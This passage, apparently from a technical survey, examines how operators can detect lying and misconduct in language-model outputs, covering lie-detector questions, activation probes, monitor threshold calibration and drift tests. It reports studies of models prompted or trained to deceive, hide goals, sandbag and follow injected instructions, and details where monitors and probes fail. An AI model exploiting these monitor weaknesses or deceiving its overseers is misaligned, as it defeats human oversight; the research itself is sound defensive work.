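$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_{j} a_j z_j\right)}$$

Training sets the weights $a_j$ and the constant $b$. A simpler version uses only the yes/no answers, but the log-probabilities can reveal smaller changes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after telling the truth and 0.6 after lying, its answer is "yes" both times, but $z_j$ falls from 2.2 to 0.4.

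All the training data came from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed either to lie or to be honest. They then kept the weights fixed and changed the test data. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that used only one group of questions:

| What changed from the training data | Questions about lying, yes/no answers | Questions about lying, log-probabilities | Ambiguous questions, log-probabilities |
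|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Lie type: lying to reach a goal, such as a sale | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Lie type: agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Author: other models with instructions to lie | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Author and training: models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Changing the type of lie affected the results most, and changing the topic had almost no effect. Some failures also don't show up in the averages. With yes/no answers to all 48 questions, the AUROC was 0.87 or higher on four versions of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to lie, but 0.46 on a fifth.

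Pacchiardi and colleagues also replaced the correct answers of truthful models with false ones. The detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it does not simply respond to false text. It seems to measure whether the model is in a state where it will keep lying. Across many prompts, its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model lied afterwards. It also raised false alarms when a model had instructions to lie but had not yet produced any text.

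To use this detector, an operator must be able to resume the author's conversation. The operator needs log-probabilities only for the author's own output, which some closed services provide. An operator who has only the finished text could ask a second model the questions instead. But that model's answers would reflect how it continues someone else's conversation, and the test with replaced answers suggests that a false statement alone would hardly change them.

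### Training a probe on activations

An activation probe looks for signs of lying inside the model as it processes the answer. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built one for Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later replicated the method. The training data consists of statements of fact with the last few words missing, each following an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. A program records the model's activations in one layer at the last five tokens of each statement. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two instructions:

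$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h_i + b)}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$. To score a reply of $T$ tokens, the program averages the weighted sums:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(w^\top h_i + b\right)$$

The probe is called linear because its score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and the constant were zero, a token with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% probability of deception. A real probe has thousands of weights, but it adds almost no computation if the model is already running.

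Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on replies in which Llama concealed insider trading, played dishonest characters or deliberately did badly on safety tests. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. They still considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence, partly because the probes sometimes flagged text that was only about deception.

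The catch rate was too high because of how the released code set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the code pooled the scores of all tokens from ordinary chats and took the 99th percentile. The method as described would instead average the token scores in each chat and choose a threshold that flags 1% of those chats. When they corrected this, the catch rate on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

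One possible reason is that chats vary in length. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 400 tokens each and low scores, while five have 10 tokens each and high scores. The short ones make up 5% of the replies but only 0.13% of the tokens. A threshold that flags 1% of tokens would flag all five, making the real false positive rate at least 5%. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

### What a reader's activations can show

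Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe used activations from the model whose replies it classified. An operator who monitors a closed model does not have access to its activations, but can run an open-weight model on the finished text and train a probe on that model's activations.

The reader's activations are a function of the text, the surrounding prompt and the reader's own weights. The author's belief is not an input. If $x$ is everything the reader receives and $S(x)$ is the probe's score, then

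$$P\big(S > t \mid x, \text{the author lied}\big) = P\big(S > t \mid x, \text{the author was honest}\big)$$

for any threshold $t$. The reader can use clues that the author left in the text, but it cannot distinguish a lie from an honest statement in exactly the same words.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny having one particular goal. The denial was a lie from one model and true from the other. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, a probe on each model's own activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A different model reading the transcripts would compute identical activations for identical transcripts, so a probe on its activations would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

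A reader may still represent whether a statement is false or lacks support. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested this with answers that six models had written from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked the claims that the documents did not support. A different model read the documents, the question and the answer, and the researchers averaged its middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens. They reduced this average to 512 numbers and trained a logistic regression on 15,090 answers.

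The AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 for four readers with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Part of this performance came from differences between authors. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, so a probe can raise its AUROC by recognising an error-prone author. When the researchers calculated the AUROC for each author separately, the best reader averaged 0.857.

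Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the same readers whether any part of the answer lacked support. The probability of "yes" had an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, far below the probes. They tried only one prompt and did not tune it, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. But small models' yes-or-no judgments of quiz answers were also poor in Gorbett and Jana's experiments, even when the models' likelihoods were informative.

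The probes transferred better to new authors than to new datasets. Leaving one author out of the training data changed the AUROC by about 0.02 at most, though all six authors were models from 2023. On a second benchmark, the probes had AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries. The AUROC also fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the reader's numerical precision accidentally differed between training and testing.

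*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) found much the same with seven readers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its classifier used 18 kinds of measurement, including perplexity, the strength of activations and the reader's attention to the source document. The classifier's best AUROC for each reader was between 0.814 and 0.837 on the benchmark that Rathmayr and colleagues used to train their probes. AUROCs fell to between 0.733 and 0.768 on a benchmark absent from the training data. Measurements of attention accounted for over 88% of the feature importance in one of the component classifiers, so perplexity contributed little. The classifier also used the score of a separate hallucination detector, which makes it a less direct test of activations.

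Both experiments concern whether a document that the reader can see supports the text. The writers may have made honest mistakes, which the probes were not trained to tell from lies.

A closer test of lie detection used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to read replies by Llama 3.3 70B. The replies came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data on role-playing, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91, so the readers' activations differed between honest and deceptive text. The probes were also tested on the other datasets, with the same author and reader but a different lie type, topic and format. Their mean AUROC there was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

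Probes trained on role-playing ranked examples of deliberate underperformance mostly in the wrong order, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The role-playing data was free conversation and the underperformance data was multiple choice, so the probes may have learned the format. On the underperformance data alone, even a model with a billion parameters reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, which also suggests a shortcut.

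A model may use different activations to recognise deception than to produce it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a probe trained on activations recorded while a model judged whether replies were deceptive, then applied while the model wrote its own replies. On one model, changing the prompt moved the probe's score as much as switching between honest and deceptive replies did. The experiment gives little support for using a probe trained while a model reads to detect lies while it writes.

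### Lies from a prompt and lies from training

In most lie detection experiments, researchers tell a model to lie, but a developer would worry more about a model that had learned to lie in training. A model trained to make false statements, however, may come to believe them or repeat them by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models that earlier researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A detector that seemed to fail on one of them may therefore have been correct that the model was not lying.

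Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to state a belief in their written reasoning and then contradict it in their answers. One reasoned that it knew the user was female but told the user it had no such information. Another deliberately made mistakes on mathematics questions written in English. The researchers removed training examples in which the reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

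They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating into French, which sometimes requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. On average, the models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. This is better evidence than the reasoning alone, but it does not establish that the model held the belief each time it lied.

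The researchers compared four detectors:

- **Older probe:** Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, applied to the reply.
- **Log-probability classifier:** Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, with 50 unrelated questions.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a new probe on the activations at the model's yes/no answer to "did you lie in the last message?"
- **Judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation and the author's reasoning, but not any system prompt that told the author to lie.

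The researchers retrained the first three detectors for every author model, using lies they had prompted. They first tested all four on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that were instructed or given incentives to answer quiz questions falsely. Detection generally improved with model capability, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

The next test used the models trained to lie. The table compares their lies with those the original models told when prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

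| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The older probe still ranked many lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold no longer worked. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chats. A detector that passes 99% of honest answers and catches only 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing it would require labelled lies of the new kind.

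The type of lie had changed along with the training, from lying about quiz answers to lying about a user's gender. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B with the gender instructions. The new type of lie was enough to reduce the older probe and the log-probability classifier to about chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, which suggests that its later decline came from the change in training.

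The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers made those models using examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, and then gave that reasoning to the judge. The judge did much worse without reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52 to 0.60 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out separate reasoning. GPT-5.5 Pro could probably tell that many of the quiz answers were wrong, but a wrong answer could be a mistake rather than a lie.

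### Training on a model's own lies

If detectors fail because they learn from lies that other models or people wrote, training them on a model's own lies might help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked models questions neutrally to establish the models' beliefs, then asked again with pressure to give a different answer. In one setting, a chess model learned that its developers would delete it if it played too well. GPT-5, which had access to the true answers, checked the resulting labels and changed about a quarter of the labels.

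The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, which changed the models' weights instead of training a probe on fixed activations. On types of lie that were in the training data, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, the AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, hardly better than without fine-tuning. The detector and the model that wrote the text started from the same model, so the training was on-policy, but it still did not solve the problem of new lie types.

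Surface similarity between types of lie predicted which detectors would transfer. A detector trained on models that denied being able to make ASCII art also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not improve performance on types left out of it.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the model may not have access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, a star beside a multiple-choice option led the model to choose that option, and the model then gave a plausible reason that did not mention the star. If the process that produces the explanation has no information about the star, training cannot teach the model to report the star's influence.

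Some answers labelled as lies may also be reflexes. An unsure model may agree with the user because of how the question is worded, without representing the answer as false. A role-play prompt may instead change what the model believes for the length of the conversation. In both cases some labels would be wrong, and a detector could score well on familiar data by learning to recognise agreement or a change of character.

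Models without fine-tuning were better at detecting lies when Hopkins and colleagues asked about the speaker in the third person. A model that is playing a character may keep up the lie when asked "Did you lie?" but can drop the character when it assesses a transcript. This fits the evidence that models are more lenient towards actions that they appear to have taken themselves. But the basic third-person prompt also let the model explain its view and give a score from 1 to 100, while the basic self-report prompt allowed only a single letter. The extra room to reason could account for some of the improvement.

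Larger models also did better. Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, higher than any fine-tuned Gemma detector scored on new types of lie. An operator without access to the author model's activations may therefore do better to start with a strong reader model that gives a third-person verdict than with a specialised detector, at least where the transcript contains evidence of the lie.

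Training a probe on the monitored model's own replies (on-policy data) can reduce false alarms. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to choose which of a model's replies an expert should check during training. When a probe trained on replies by other leading models had to catch nearly all the lies in an 8-billion-parameter model's replies, it also flagged more than half of the honest ones. Training the probe on the model's own replies lowered that share.

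This experiment changed the author of the text but kept the same kind of task, so matching the author could help. Hopkins and colleagues already matched the author, but their detectors failed when the type of lie changed.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues also tested probes trained on a different deception dataset. With thresholds that caught 90% of lies, a probe trained on the matching dataset flagged 0.3% of honest replies by Llama 70B and 1.9% by Qwen 32B. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest replies by Llama, but 43% to 67% by Qwen.

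### What probes learn instead of lying

Probes may transfer badly because they learn something that merely accompanies lies in their training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in eight published probes. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said, even if it suited the character.

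In this data, the system prompt reveals the label, because only the characters make false statements. The researchers therefore inserted both the true and the false reply after the character's prompt. The true reply is then off-policy, since the model would not normally give it while playing that character. Many of the probes failed on these pairs.

Three further tests each set truth against one possible shortcut:

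- **Likelihood:** the prompt contained examples with deliberately wrong answers and a rule that rewarded them, which made a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **A character's belief:** the prompt described a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but the true answer was in round brackets and the false one in square brackets.

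All eight probes failed at least one test. The likelihood test is especially relevant to text from another source, because a probe that has learned to treat unlikely text as dishonest will flag a true statement just because the model would not have written it. Using activations instead of log-probabilities does not remove this problem if the probe detects likelihood in the activations.

With better training data, a probe can separate truth from these shortcuts. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and included answers that conflicted with the instructions. The new probe passed all three tests and separated the characters' true replies from their false ones better than the older probes did.

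Another approach removes parts of the activations that reflect the training dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* does this with principal components, the directions in which a model's activations vary most across a dataset. A judge model compares the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and rates whether the difference could represent deception in other settings. The probe then uses only the components with the best ratings.

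For Llama 3.1 8B, this method closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and one trained on the target data when the target was insider trading, and 25% when it was deliberate underperformance. If the transferred probe had scored 0.60 and the probe trained on the target data 0.90, the method would have raised the score to about 0.83 for insider trading and 0.68 for deliberate underperformance. The method seems to work by discarding features of style and topic, but it cannot supply information that the reading model never had.

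Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues took the opposite approach and used far more data. Their training set contains 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, including factual lies, deception games and false reports about software tools. Nearly all of it is off-policy for the models they tested. In most examples, the conversation shows which statement is false, so the researchers could use the same labels for every model.

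They also used more complex probes that combine activations from six layers and many tokens. To check an agent's latest action, a program adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It then supplies each possible answer in turn and calculates

$$S = f(\text{"No."}) - f(\text{"Yes."})$$

where $f$ is the probe's estimate that the answer is a falsehood. The difference is high when a denial looks false and an admission looks true. Subtracting also cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

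The agent did not choose either answer, so this is a form of off-policy lie detection. A few months earlier, FAR.AI's deception team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, had called it an open question whether such detectors were practical. The new probes are strong evidence that they can be practical. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which software agents pursue hidden side tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes improved with more training data and took far less computation than the text monitors.

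The probes also worked well on models with hidden goals in Cooney and colleagues' setting, where the earlier detectors had failed. This suggests that the earlier probes failed partly because of their narrow training data and simple design, and that lies a model was trained to tell do leave a usable signal in its activations. It also weakens the case for requiring on-policy training data, if the off-policy data is varied enough.

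There is less evidence that the probes work in everyday use. The SHADE-Arena agents had instructions to pursue the side tasks, most of the training conversations are artificial, and only 5.5% of the training conversations contain written reasoning. The probes also need the agent's activations. A company can use the probes on a model it runs, but an outside monitor of a closed model still has only the text.

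## Calibrating and testing a monitor for another model's text

To use a score as a monitor, an operator has to pick a threshold and decide what happens to text that crosses it. A threshold that works for one author can fail badly for another.

### Choosing text for the threshold

Suppose a scorer's average surprisal on one assistant's harmless replies follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 bits and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 4.16 bits flags 1% of them. If the operator uses the same monitor on another company's assistant, whose harmless replies average 3.5 bits with the same spread, it flags 9% of those replies. If that assistant's harmless replies averaged 2.5 bits instead, the monitor would flag fewer than 1 in 2,000. There would be fewer false alarms, but the assistant's harmful replies would probably stay below the threshold too.

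A new domain can have the same effect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, set a separate threshold for each of eight categories of text, such as legislation and user reviews, because their detector's scores on human text varied so much between them. A more extreme case is the monitor that flagged nearly all harmless Swahili until its data included 20 Swahili examples.

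To set the monitor's threshold, the operator needs harmless text from the monitored model, drawn from the domain where the monitor will be used and scored with the same context as in deployment. This text is fairly easy to get if misconduct is rare. If 1 output in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a bad one, and a single bad output would barely move the threshold.

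### A million outputs a day

Suppose a model produces a million outputs a day and 100 of them are bad. The monitor has a 1% false positive rate and 46% recall, about the average that Feng and colleagues' best combination of scores achieved.

| | Bad outputs | Harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1 alarm in 200 is genuine. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 335 hours a day checking alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%.

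The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a software agent may give a monitor many chances to raise an alarm during one task. If the monitor scores 20 steps with a 1% false positive rate on each, and the errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless tasks. The share could range from 1% to 20%, depending on how the errors overlap. Reviewers usually have to look at the whole task, so the operator should set the false positive limit per task.

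### Conformal calibration

An operator could choose a threshold that exactly 10% of the harmless examples exceed. On new text it would flag slightly more than 10% on average, because the threshold was fitted to those examples. Conformal calibration corrects for this. Here is how it works with 19 harmless replies and a 10% limit:

1. Score the 19 replies and sort them. Suppose the three highest scores are 5.2, 4.9 and 4.4 bits.
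2. Find the largest number of replies, $k$, that may score above the threshold. With $n$ replies and a limit of $\varepsilon$, the rule is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $(k+1)/20$ must be at most 0.1, so $k$ is 1.
3. The threshold is the next score down, 4.9 bits, and the monitor flags any new reply that scores above it.

This works because if a new harmless reply comes from the same source as the 19, it is equally likely to have any rank from first to twentieth among the 20. It exceeds 4.9 bits only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on the quality of the scorer. With 99 replies and a 5% limit, the rule allows four above the threshold.

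The argument requires the calibration replies and the new reply to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 replies is equally probable. This holds when all 20 are drawn independently from one source, but generally fails when the new reply comes from another author or domain.

Calibration can fail on new tasks even when the monitored model stays the same. Gao monitored an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B for signs that it would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of cases where the agent behaved harmlessly flagged 19% to 20% of them on new tasks. For the main activation monitor, Gao calculates that chance would produce a result this bad less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

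*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on a safety judge's error rate, but it also holds only for one fixed text generator and one distribution of prompts.

The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With only 19 replies, about 8% of those sets would give a threshold whose real false positive rate is above 20%. A stricter version keeps the real rate within the limit $\alpha$ for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. According to Gao, this takes at least

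$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. With $\delta$ at 5%, that means 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. The 0.005% rate in the example of a million outputs would take about 60,000.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both versions while a model is still writing. A separate model, the verifier, scores the output for safety at every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below the threshold. The alarm can stop the output, call a stronger verifier or send the output to a person. Each complete output counts as one case, so the limit covers the chance of any false alarm anywhere in that output. In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within their limits.

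A monitor can stay within its false alarm limit and still catch nothing. When false alarms were limited to about 30%, a verifier trained to check mathematical reasoning caught over 90% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions, while Mistral's own log-probabilities caught about 50%. The verifier also has to suit the data. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of this work, reports that with a 20% false alarm limit, the monitor caught 99.5% of the harmful outputs in one set, where the verifier had trained on similar data. It caught 32% in another set, where the verifier was a general-purpose guard model.

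Schirmer and colleagues can instead set a limit on missed cases by calibrating on unsafe outputs. This requires labelled examples of misconduct, and the limit does not apply to new kinds.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use much the same counting argument to test for machine authorship. They compare a text's score with those of $m$ human texts from the same category and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of human texts with a higher score}}{1 + m}$$

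If 2 of 99 human texts score higher, $p$ is 0.03, and the detector labels the text as machine-written at a 5% limit but not at a 1% limit. If the category is unknown, the detector uses the highest $p$ from the eight categories.

On new texts from the same sources, a monitor with a 1% limit on false positives had false positive rates of 0% to 2.7%, depending on the category, and detected 83% to 99% of machine texts. On RAID, an outside benchmark, the monitor flagged 0.7% of human texts at the same limit but detected only 45% of GPT-4's texts. A monitor's recall can therefore fall by about half even when its false positive rate stays near the limit.

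### How far an error rate can move

If an operator knows a monitor's error rate on one source of text, there is a mathematical limit on how different the rate can be on another. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of text from the two sources, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the monitor is wrong about text $x$ and 0 if it is right. The difference between the error rates is

$$\sum_x \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)f(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)} \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

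The inequality holds because the sum is largest when the monitor is wrong about every text that $P$ produces more often than $Q$ and right about all the others. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit in the other direction, so the error rate can rise or fall by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

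*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) uses a bound of this kind to argue that tests on a fixed set of responses can miss failures in a model's own output. For a loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$, it gives the bound as $2L_{\max}\mathrm{TV}$, which is correct but twice as large as necessary. The factor of 2 is needed only if the loss can go as low as $-L_{\max}$. An error rate cannot be negative, so the factor should be 1.

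Suppose one author writes the letters A, B and C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a second author writes them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The total variation distance for a single letter is 0.1. A monitor that flags every B and C would flag 30% of the first author's letters and 40% of the second's, which is the largest difference that this distance allows.

The bound becomes nearly useless for longer texts. In 400 letters, one author writes about 280 As and the other about 240, each with a standard deviation below 10. Checking for more than 260 As identifies the author about 98% of the time, so the distance is at least 0.96. The bound then allows a monitor with a 1% error rate on one author to have almost any error rate on the other.

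Texts from two real sources can differ greatly in distribution even when they are short. In 200-token passages, the best detector that Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues built with local calibration caught 55% of GPT-5.4's texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, so the distance between the two sources is at least 0.54. The bound therefore can't rule out a safety monitor that flags 1% of harmless human text and 55% of harmless GPT-5.4 text. Most monitors would probably do much better, because the bound has to cover the worst possible one, but an operator can find out only by measuring the monitor's false-positive rate on each source.

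### Reusing labels from an older model

Labelling enough text from every new model is expensive, but an operator may already have labelled text from an older one. Off-policy evaluation uses such text to estimate how the new model performs on average. The classic method weights each old response by the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's. This fails on long texts because the ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If the new model gives each token of a 500-token reply a probability 2% lower than the old model did, the reply's weight is about 0.00004.

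Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid likelihoods altogether. Their method starts with a judge model's scores $\hat g$ for $N$ new responses $\tilde z_j$, then corrects the average using $n$ old responses $z_i$ that have human scores $g^*$:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g^*(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Old responses get more weight if their embeddings are close to those of the new responses. The method finds the weights by optimal transport, which minimises the total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other.

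Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.10 and is accurate on short ones. Half of the old model's answers are long, but 80% of the new model's are. If the judge gives the new model an average of 0.70, an unweighted correction lowers this to 0.65. Weighting the old answers to match the new model's mix of long and short answers lowers it to 0.62, which is correct.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of other models. With a weighted combination of small judge models, the average error was 0.049, compared with 0.086 for an unweighted correction. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge used without correction, had an error of 0.153.

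The method assumes that both models receive the same kinds of prompts and that the old responses cover the same regions of embedding space as the new ones. It also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. The last assumption is doubtful for many monitoring tasks, because a program with a security hole can have nearly the same embedding as the safe version.

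In principle, an operator could replace the human score with a record of whether the monitor was wrong, to estimate its error rate on a new author. Xiang and colleagues did not test this. An average error of 0.05 may be acceptable for a win rate but is far too large for checking a 1% false positive rate. The estimate is also an average over many outputs, so it cannot show whether any one of them is safe.

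### A test before deployment

A convincing test would cover a grid of scorers, authors and domains. With three scorers, six authors and four domains, there are 72 combinations, though all the scorers can use the same texts. The operator would run it as follows:

1. **Hold out whole authors.** Use some authors to choose the scorer and tune the monitor, and keep the others for the final test. Prompts should not overlap either. In one published benchmark, Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct test requests also appeared in the training set.
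2. **Test the old threshold.** Apply the threshold from the development authors to each held-out author. This estimates what will happen when a new model arrives.
3. **Recalibrate and test again.** Set a new threshold with part of the held-out author's harmless text, then test on the rest. This measures how much recall is left once the false positive rate is right.
4. **Report every combination.** Fix each threshold before looking at the test results, then give recall and the false positive rate separately for each scorer, author and domain.

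The harmless text should include unusual but legitimate material, and the bad cases should include kinds of misconduct that the operator did not use for tuning. If a model will monitor its own actions, the test cases have to include some of those actions.

Results at the working threshold matter because a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless there. One of Gao's activation monitors had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts by the agent, but with a threshold set for a 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instructions. A monitor with a low false-alarm rate overall can also have a much higher rate on one type of case. A text-based monitor in the same experiment flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack. Gao had set a minimum recall of 80% in advance, and no monitor reached it at both the 5%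 and 10% limits.

The test also needs enough cases to give narrow confidence intervals. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it catches 20 of 40 bad cases, the interval for its recall runs from 34% to 66%.

### Noticing that the model has changed

A passing result applies to the model version the operator tested. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same.

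An operator who repeats an ordinary significance test every day will eventually get a false alarm by chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a common test of this kind after every new observation, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

A sequential test avoids this problem. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe one that works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, a program scores a behaviour such as toxicity from 0 to 1, giving $b_t$ for the original model's reply and $b'_t$ for the current model's. The wealth then becomes

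$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small changes that the operator doesn't mind, and is zero if any change matters.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the wealth does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks, so an alarm at 20 keeps the lifetime false alarm rate at or below 5%. If the model has changed and the wealth grows by 3% per prompt, it passes 20 after about 100 prompts.

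Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and saved ten versions during the process. Even for the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The test detects only changes in the behaviour it scores, so a toxicity test could miss that a model has started writing insecure code. For a likelihood monitor, the natural score to use in the test is the monitor's own, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

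The operator should track scores on live traffic as well, because repeating the same prompts will not reveal a change in what users ask. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can also come from the prompts, the tools, the retrieval system or the rules on refusals.

If the monitor is itself a commercial model, a shift in scores might mean that the monitor has changed. Li addresses this by having the monitor regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled texts, so a shift in their scores can only come from the monitor. This method detected a switch between two versions of Gemini in all 60 runs. Keeping a copy of an open-weight scorer avoids the problem.

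An operator who knows that the monitored model has been updated can retest the monitor without waiting for an alarm. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained activation probes on two models and reused them after updates. Quantisation lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning. Updating the monitored model doesn't change a likelihood monitor's scorer, but it may change the text being scored, so the monitor's threshold needs checking too.

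### What to do with the score

A likelihood score works well for deciding what people should read first. If reviewers have time for 200 outputs a day, they can read the 200 most unusual. Ranking by raw surprisal would fill the queue with text from whichever author is hardest to predict. Converting each score to a $p$-value, using harmless text from the same author and domain, puts the authors on a common scale. Picking 200 outputs from a million this way requires about 5,000 calibration texts per author and domain, because with fewer, too many outputs tie for the lowest possible $p$-value.

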